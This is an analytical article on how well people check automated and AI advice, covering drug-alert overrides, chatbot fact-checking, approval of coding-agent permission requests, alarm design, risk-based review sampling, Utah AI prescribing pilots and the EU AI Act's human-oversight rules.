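Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues (2017), in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients*, analysed 390,841 prescriptions from Israel's largest tertiary hospital. Of these, 37.1% triggered at least one alert, and doctors accepted only 5.3% of the alerts. In two departments, an expert panel judged 88.6% of the overrides justified, although doctors and researchers often blame overrides on alert fatigue, a decline in attention after too many alerts.

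A rough estimate from these figures suggests that most alerts were not useful and that doctors missed most of the useful ones. Out of 100 alerts, doctors accepted about five and overrode about 95, of which about 11 deserved a different response. If all the accepted alerts were useful, about 16 of the 100 were useful and doctors acted on a third of them. This estimate applies the panel's verdicts from two departments to the whole hospital. In the Berlin experiments, operators who could check similarly unreliable alarms missed very few true ones, but their check was quick and always right.

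The Israeli researchers also found that doctors accepted alerts at about half the usual rate on night shifts and about one and a half times the usual rate at weekends. Hospitals tend to have fewer staff at both times, so if thin staffing were the cause, acceptance should probably have changed in the same direction. Doctors on night shifts may also be more tired or see different patients.

In another study that Poly's group reviewed, Ahn and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors usually have less time, but they may also give drugs for shorter periods, which can make an interaction less of a concern. This comparison can't show which difference explains the higher override rate.

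Researchers sometimes infer fatigue from the override rate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. It suggests that doctors were getting more alerts than before, which could lead to fatigue, but also mentions differences between outpatients and hospital patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as a habit that false alerts can create. If overriding is a habit, doctors would override even an alert that looked different from the usual false ones. An override rate can't test this, because it doesn't distinguish a habit from a series of correct decisions.

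### Fact-checking a chatbot

Chatbot users can often check an answer with a web search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded how often people did so. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. Participants could write to the chatbot, open a Google search with one click or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

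On each question, 36–38% of people opened no source besides the chatbot, and 28% opened none during the whole experiment. Most people visited ordinary websites, as opposed to AI tools, either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63), while only 54 did so for some. People were no more likely to open another source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were somewhat more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

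The pay gave people little reason to check. Participants earned £12.50 an hour, plus an accuracy bonus of ten pence per question. Because half the answers were wrong, checking one perfectly would have earned them an extra five pence on average, equal to about 14 seconds' pay. Those who checked every answer probably had other motives, such as curiosity or a wish to be right.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, as the cost model predicts for anyone who thinks an answer is probably right. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so checking may have lowered people's trust by exposing mistakes.

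People with more trust were also more likely to write to the same chatbot again. Yazan and colleagues call this a clear case of overreliance, since these people used the chatbot to verify its own answers. That may be too harsh, because some messages may have been ordinary follow-up questions, and the chatbot could search the web again before replying. People were slightly more accurate on questions where they wrote to it more than they usually did. Asking again can therefore expose some errors, but the chatbot may also make the same error again for the same reason.

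Opening more ordinary websites was not clearly linked to accuracy, possibly in part because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. People who used other AI tools more were more accurate on average. But each person did no better on the questions where they used these tools more, so the heavier users may already have been better at the task.

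Half of the participants got a friendly version of the chatbot that used emojis and enthusiastic language. They agreed with more of its wrong answers than the other participants did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they checked.

The study recorded what people did, which is better evidence than asking them afterwards. However, most people who began the survey left after the introduction, which Yazan and colleagues blame on the tracking extension. Those who stayed may have been unusual, and some may have checked more because they knew the researchers could see whether they did.

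### Sources, explanations and warnings

Few studies of chatbots look directly at whether people check the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people use AI output that may be false. All 18 measured whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they verified what it said. Most of these are experiments, so they show what can affect people's behavior but not how often people check answers in everyday use.

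The review concludes that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than explanations do. It cites an experiment in which Kim and colleagues gave people answers with or without explanations and sources. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. When answers came with explanations, people rated them more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and accepted more wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it seem complete. The maze experiments suggest that explanations can help when they make a mistake easy to see.

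General warnings, which don't show which answers need checking, had weak or mixed effects. Kıyak and colleagues found that showing some medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that drawing attention to AI as the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe particular false claims.

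It is less clear whether having a chatbot makes people check less. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim's group in which people with an AI checked medical answers less and did worse than people without one. They also describe a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people looking for the best of several options visited fewer websites if they used ChatGPT rather than Google, but chose equally well. Visiting fewer websites therefore does harm only if the extra visits would have improved the decision.

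Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had made up. These cases show that some lawyers fail to check, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because lawyers who find and delete a false citation leave no public record.

### How researchers check AI-written code

Programmers can check code by running it, which takes little effort but may reveal only the most obvious errors. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey, mostly of people at American universities. Each person described one task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable.

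| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a graph or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Comparing results with a known answer | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by a colleague | 2.0% |

Many people described more than one check, and the combination depended on the task. When researchers wanted to fix an error in a program, 31 of 88 mentioned only running the code, compared with 7 of 59 for mathematical and scientific computing. This difference makes sense, since running a program shows whether an error message has disappeared but not whether an equation is right. Still, the researchers who only ran the code may not have checked enough, because a program can run without errors after a repair that has damaged another part of it.

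Some of the accounts resemble the experimental results on effort. One researcher wrote that the longer or more complicated the code got, "the less I read it", and that they then tended to just run it and see what happened. Several people who had asked for a graph said they could judge it by sight. Looking may be enough to check a change of color, but a graph can look correct even when the program made a mistake in selecting the data.

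People's confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's output was almost unrelated to the number of checks they described (a correlation of 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). People may therefore feel able to judge the output because they trust the tool. Brief written answers may also be too crude a measure of checking to reveal a relationship.

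The survey can't show how often researchers accepted faulty code. People may have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention, or described more care than they took. The low figure for automated tests also partly reflects how researchers program, since only 28.7% of them used unit tests, a common kind of automated test, about half the time or more. O'Brien and colleagues add that most of the researchers were not yet using agents that could run code and write their own tests.

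### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent can edit files and run commands by itself, but may first ask the user for permission. The user must then decide many times a day whether to read a request or just approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own coding agent approved 97% of permission requests.

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users also reject 3% of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. Users who catch 90% of the dangerous requests would approve 96.9% of all requests, while users who catch only 14% would approve 97.0%. Distinguishing the two groups would require knowing how many requests were dangerous and how many of those the users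 rejected.

One would also need to know how long a careful check takes and how much harm it could prevent. If reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, reading 1,000 takes more than five and a half hours. Finding one dangerous command would be worth that time if the command could delete a company's database, but not if it could only delete a temporary file.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. This fits the explanation that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because one check of a plan can affect many later actions. But people can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rejection rates aren't comparable measures of care.

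The approval rate also leaves out actions for which users have turned off permission requests. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission requests.

In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with about 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. People who found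 the agent unreliable may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed.

Anthropic tested more directly whether people notice dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

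This is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the 97% approval rate, because every planted command deserved rejection. But the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it published the results when it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The decline over a session could come from tiredness, habit or learning that nearly every request was harmless. Testers who approved requests quickly may also have reached 50 sooner, in which case part of the decline reflects differences between testers.

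### Unequal costs of checking

The same check can be much harder for one person than for another. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do when AI tools don't suit their language, internet connection or need for reliable information. Of these users, 84.6% said they checked AI answers against other sources, usually Google.

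This figure measures how many people say they check, not how many answers they check. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, about 72% of people opened another source at least once, but only about 62% did so on any one question. Surveys of whether people verify AI answers will therefore make checking look more common than records of whether they checked each answer would.

Among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% said they checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. The cost model predicts this difference if people check more when they expect more errors. Checking could also have led to the complaints, because people who check are more likely to discover errors.

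Among people who complained of slow loading or the need for a stronger connection, 80.7% said they checked, compared with 87.2% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but Oyemike and colleagues plausibly suggest that people with a poor connection check less because they need the same connection to look up the answer. Under the cost model, these people should accept more errors than others, even if they care just as much about being right. If the AI is also less accurate about their country, they have more errors to find and each one is harder to find.

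The survey didn't measure the time or money people spent on checking. It recruited people through social media and professional networks, and most were young and well educated and used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for people with less education or worse connections, who were less likely to take part.

### Workload, habit and alert quality

Evidence from everyday use agrees with the experiments in several ways. When most warnings or requests are harmless, people treat few of them as dangerous, and they use different checks when a task makes errors harder to see. They also differ greatly, as the Berlin operators did. But the number of alerts, their quality and the time people have to deal with them often change together, so it is hard to tell which of these leads people to override an alert.

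For example, suppose a hospital sets its software to warn doctors about less serious problems. The number of alerts rises from 20 a day to 100, but only ten a day are valid in either case.

| | 20 alerts, all judged correctly | 100 alerts, all judged correctly | 100 alerts, half the valid ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts accepted | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| False alerts overridden | 10 | 90 | 90 |
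| Override rate | 50% | 90% | 95% |

The override rate rises from 50% to 90% without fatigue because more of the alerts are false. If doctors then start to miss half of the valid alerts, the rate rises only another five percentage points, although this is the change that could harm patients. A link between more alerts and more overrides is therefore weak evidence of fatigue unless researchers also measure how doctors respond to valid alerts.

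Wickens and colleagues did measure this in air traffic controllers, and found that they responded to true alerts no worse where false alerts were more common. But Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands later in a session. The two groups differed in training, in the possible consequences of a mistake and in whether they could see a danger without the alert, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

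## What this means for human oversight

Organisations often ask a person to approve an automated aid's recommendations so that someone can catch its mistakes. In many of the studies so far, people caught few of them. To improve results, an organisation can change what evidence people have, which cases they see, when they see the advice or how much time they get. It can also take some decisions away from people.

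### When no check is possible

After the experiment in which operators could not check alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommended that organisations automate the response if more than half of the alarms are true (a PPV above 0.5), because most operators would follow every alarm anyway. If fewer than half are true and a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, they recommended giving operators clear and binding orders instead of a choice.

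The first piece of advice fits the data. At a PPV of 0.7, operators with a mixed strategy followed 84% of their alarms on average. If they chose which alarms to follow at random, they were right about 64% of the time, while following every alarm would have made them right 70% of the time.

However, one half is the right threshold only because operators lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm. The formula for the threshold, F / (F + M), can give a very different result when the losses differ. The last two rows of the table are invented examples.

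| Alarm | Loss from a miss | Loss from a false alarm | Respond if the PPV is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin simulation | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Fire alarm in a hotel | 40 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Alarm that stops a factory to prevent a minor defect | 4 | 40 | 0.91 |

If 70% of the factory's alarms are true, automatically stopping production loses an average of 12 units per alarm, while ignoring the alarms loses 2.8. The hotel, however, should respond to every alarm even if four in five are false. An organisation therefore has to estimate the losses from responding and from ignoring before deciding which responses to automate.

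Binding rules are one way to deal with unequal losses. Manzey and colleagues recommend that operators respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV. If the absence of an alarm doesn't reliably mean there is no problem, operators should also keep checking the raw data, if available. Airline pilots already have to respond to every warning from TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft on a collision course, and most chemical plants have a similar rule.

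A person who must respond to every alarm may be needed to carry out the response, but they give no protection against false alarms because they aren't judging whether each alarm is real. At a PPV of 0.1, they will make nine unnecessary responses for every necessary one. The Berlin experiments didn't test whether operators keep obeying an order to respond to every alarm after many false ones.

People outside the laboratory often know something that the alarm system doesn't, and this is the best objection to automating the response. An engineer may know, for example, that someone is welding under a smoke detector. The Berlin operators had no such knowledge, because true and false alarms looked the same and came in random order. To find out whether its staff do better, an organisation can look at the alarms they ignored. If 60% of all alarms are false and 60% of the ignored ones are too, staff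 are not distinguishing true alarms from false ones. If 90% of the ignored ones are false, the staff's judgment is worth keeping.

### Alarms that show how likely a problem is

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether a problem is almost certain or barely possible. A likelihood alarm system uses different signals for these cases, such as red for a probable problem and yellow for a possible one. People can then save their checks for the signals where checking is most useful.

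Suppose that 30 of every 100 alarms are true and either kind of mistake loses four points. A graded system divides the same alarms into 30 red ones, 24 of them true, and 70 yellow ones, six of them true. The table shows the points lost by someone who always makes the best choice.

| Price of a check | Points lost with identical alarms | Points lost with graded alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 20 (check all) | 20 (check all) |
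| 0.5 points | 50 (check all) | 39 (check red, ignore yellow) |
| 1 point | 100 (check all) | 48 (follow red, ignore yellow) |
| No check possible | 120 (ignore all) | 48 (follow red, ignore yellow) |

In this example, grading makes no difference when checks cost very little and helps more as they become more expensive.

Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with ordinary ones in an experiment where people also had a second task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with more alarms and did better at both tasks. Being able to check alarms improved decisions about them under both systems, but checking harmed performance on the second task only with ordinary alarms. The best results came from combining graded alarms with the chance to check them.

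Two later studies were less encouraging. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey varied the proportions of the different alerts and the cost of checking them. The proportions made no difference to performance. When checks cost more, graded alarms had no advantage over ordinary ones, although the example above suggests they should help most then. People may have kept checking alarms that were hardly worth checking, as many of the Berlin operators did. If so, they didn't use the extra information to save time.

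Grades can also become misleading. If real problems become ten times rarer relative to harmless events, a red light that was right 80% of the time will be right only about 29% of the time. The device will still show the same color, so someone has to keep measuring how often each grade is correct.

### Letting the AI decide the clear cases

An organisation can also use an AI's confidence to decide which cases a person sees. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with a fact-checking task. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They received a 35-cent bonus for each correct answer, had a chance to win $20 more, and could click through to a Google search. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example,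 about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed the AI. But the difference between people and the AI varied greatly with the AI's confidence. When its estimate was 0.5, following it would have been no better than tossing a coin, and people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people were right less often than it was because they overruled it too much.

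The researchers used these results to calculate the most accurate division of work, in which the AI decides when its estimate is below 0.33 or above 0.69 and people decide the rest. In the second stage, new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies.

| Policy | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
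| People decide everything and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | about 73.3% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% |

Requiring a person to decide every case reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with the best policy. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Three levels of probability worked as well as exact numbers, which is useful for designing graded alarms.

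People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it put the probability at 0.5, as the cost model predicts, since a check is worth less when the aid is more likely to be right. Yet they still followed confident advice too little. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgment, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. A warning against overreliance might have made participants less accurate.

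Their calculation treats accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as equally bad. A newspaper that minds printing false statements more would let the AI approve fewer. The policy also depends on accurate probabilities, which the researchers could calculate because they already knew which statements were true. If the statements changed, the AI might become confidently wrong, and nobody would check the cases it decided alone.

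People also add less as the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from the middle of that year. The best policy sent a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The participants were members of the public who spent about 47 seconds on average on each statement, so professional fact-checkers might add more. Still, for tasks like this one, better accuracy is becoming a weak reason to have a person decide each case. A person may still be needed to take responsibility for the decisions or to notice when the AI gets worse.

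### Making people think before they accept

Some designers leave the decision with a person but make it harder to accept advice immediately. The program may hide the advice for a while, require the user to give their own answer first, or ask them to explain why the advice could be wrong. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first one.

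Vasconcelos and colleagues report that Buçinca's group found in 2021 that such measures made people follow less wrong advice but also less correct advice. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that a forced delay reduces acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% and of correct advice from 95% to 90%. Suppose also that people who reject wrong advice find the right answer, and that people who reject correct advice give a wrong one.

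| Per 1,000 cases | AI is right 60% of the time | AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented | 80 | 20 |
| Errors added | 30 | 45 |
| Net result | 50 fewer errors | 25 more errors |

With these figures, the delay reduces errors only if the AI is right less than 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the delay is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

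Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. In another study it cites, an AI gave some people only part of a solution and left them to work out the rest. These people relied less on wrong answers than people who got no explanation, but a complete solution worked better still. That agrees with the maze experiments, where people caught more errors when the explanation made the errors easier to see.

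Forcing people to think also takes time. Among people with timers in the experiment with sick aliens, those who had to answer before seeing the advice accepted bad advice less often but took about a third longer over each alien. In a job where a first answer takes as long as doing the whole task alone, the aid would save no time. A delay doesn't guarantee that people will think about the case, since someone with other work can do that work while they wait.

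Unlike a delay, a required first answer records what people thought before they saw the advice, so an organisation can tell when the advice changed their minds and whether the change was an improvement. The organisation could require first answers in a small sample of cases to get this information without slowing down the rest.

### Dividing a reviewer's time

Many organisations promise that a person will review every automated decision. Suppose an aid recommends decisions in 400 cases a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking every case would take 20 hours. A reviewer with six hours available can check 120 cases, or 30%, so the organisation would need four such reviewers to check them all.

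An organization with only one reviewer must decide how to use that person's six hours. Suppose that 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong and that a proper check catches 80% of errors. The reviewer could spend 54 seconds on every case, but might then catch only 20% of the errors. Or the reviewer could properly check 120 cases, chosen either at random or by a risk score. Suppose the 120 cases with the highest scores contain 14 of the 20 errors, and the top 100 contain 13.

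| How the reviewer spends six hours | Errors among the cases reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 cases, 54 seconds each | 20 | 4.0 |
| 120 cases chosen at random | 6 | 4.8 |
| The 120 riskiest cases | 14 | 11.2 |
| The 100 riskiest cases and 20 random others | 13.5 | 10.8 |

Reviewing everything produces the worst result here. It would be better than reviewing a random sample only if the 54-second review caught more than 24% of errors.

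Checking the riskiest cases catches more than twice as many errors as checking random ones, provided the risk score is good. If the score comes from the AI's own confidence, reviewers will miss the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Reviewers who checked only the riskiest 120 cases would never discover this, because they wouldn't see the other 280.

The policy in the last row may therefore be the best. It catches 0.4 fewer errors a day on average, but it also includes random checks on the rest of the cases. In this example, those checks would find about eight errors in 21 working days. If they found 16, the risk score might have stopped working, though with numbers this small the rise could also be due to chance. A case that is unlikely to be wrong may still deserve a check if a mistake would be very serious.

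### Review that loosens in stages

An organisation can also start by checking everything, then check less as it gathers evidence. Utah is trying this in a pilot where an AI issues acne prescriptions to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them each day. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

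In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, but in the second they can only correct it after the patient has received it. A weekly sample leaves some prescriptions unread and mainly measures how often the AI is wrong. That may be reasonable for this pilot, because the AI can only choose from approved treatments, offers no oral medicines and doesn't treat severe acne. A mistake will usually do less harm than one with a heart drug.

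But 100 patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. If one prescription in 1,000 would cause serious harm, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10% among 100 patients and about 39% among 500. Nolla Health, the company behind the pilot, also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Like the high approval rates for coding agents, this figure doesn't show how many of the wrong recommendations clinicians caught.

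The price of the service helps explain why review has to loosen. Prescriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a three-minute review costs $6, more than the patient pays for the month, so the company has a financial reason to review less. But its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) also gives it a reason to look for mistakes, because it forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

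An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, reports that physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then review a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible, since good results with one kind of drug are weak evidence about another. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), defending the program, wrote that the AI must also pass complex cases and cases with conflicting information to a physician. The pilot combines this risk-based selection with random selection, which can catch cases that the AI wrongly treats as simple and so doesn't pass on.

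The department was replying to the state's Medical Licensing Board, which in April 2026 strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The acne pilot has raised legal doubts too. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

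### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and migration. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

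- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output, in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

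The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already come under EU safety law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives both dates, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the first.

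The new regulation also relaxes a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Article 14 is addressed mainly to providers, but many causes of the bias are outside their control. For example, a provider can decide whether a program shows the evidence behind its advice, but the employer decides how many cases each person has to finish in a day.

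Knowing about automation bias is also unlikely to prevent it. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who were warned about errors opened more pages but did not choose significantly better applicants. Letting people experience a failure seemed to work better in the life-support simulation, so a training session with real examples of the system's mistakes may reduce automation bias more than a slide about it.

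The two-person rule could help if the two people work separately. If each catches 54% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch about 79%. If they miss the same errors, the second person catches nothing new. In the earlier example, a second proper check of every case would also raise the work from 20 hours a day to 40.

### Whether oversight is possible without time

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention workload or the time people need for each case. It doesn't apply yet, so no court has decided whether an organisation can comply without providing that time. A reviewer who has 54 seconds for a three-minute check can override the system but often won't know when they should. It is hard to call that effective oversight of individual decisions, and giving the reviewer more authority wouldn't make it effective.

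Except for the rule about identification, the article doesn't require a person to check every output. Someone who checks a random sample, watches the error rate and can stop the system may oversee it better than someone who approves 400 cases a day without reading them. The sample has to be large enough, though, and the person needs a check that can expose errors. Sampling also does little for an applicant who was wrongly rejected and whose case wasn't sampled, unless they have another way to get a person to look at it.

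### Measuring whether oversight works

An organisation can find out how well its reviewers catch errors by keeping a few records.

| Record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How well checks work |
| Share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject | Whether more caution is causing new errors |
| Minutes available per case, compared with minutes needed | Whether a proper check is possible |
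| Errors that a second person finds in a random sample of accepted cases | What both the aid and the reviewer missed |
| Catch rates early and late in a shift | Whether checking gets worse with time |

An organisation can measure a reviewer's work by planting errors among the cases the reviewer opens. Planting them among all incoming cases also tests how the organisation selects cases for review. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked the 120 riskiest cases would catch 80% of the errors in those cases, but only 56% of all errors. The test of selection is fair only if planted errors get the same risk scores that real ones would.

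A useful estimate of a reviewer's catch rate needs a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 31% to 83%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%. At two planted errors a day, reaching 100 takes 50 working days. Someone also has to remove every planted error before it affects a real person.

Planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If 20 real errors a day pass through the system, two planted ones make little difference. If there are only two real errors a week, planting two a day makes errors six times as common in a five-day week. Reviewers who notice this have a good reason to check more carefully, so planting errors may improve oversight as well as measure it. But the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues. Planted errors may also be easier to spot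 than real ones, so the organisation still needs a second person to look through unaltered cases that reviewers accepted.
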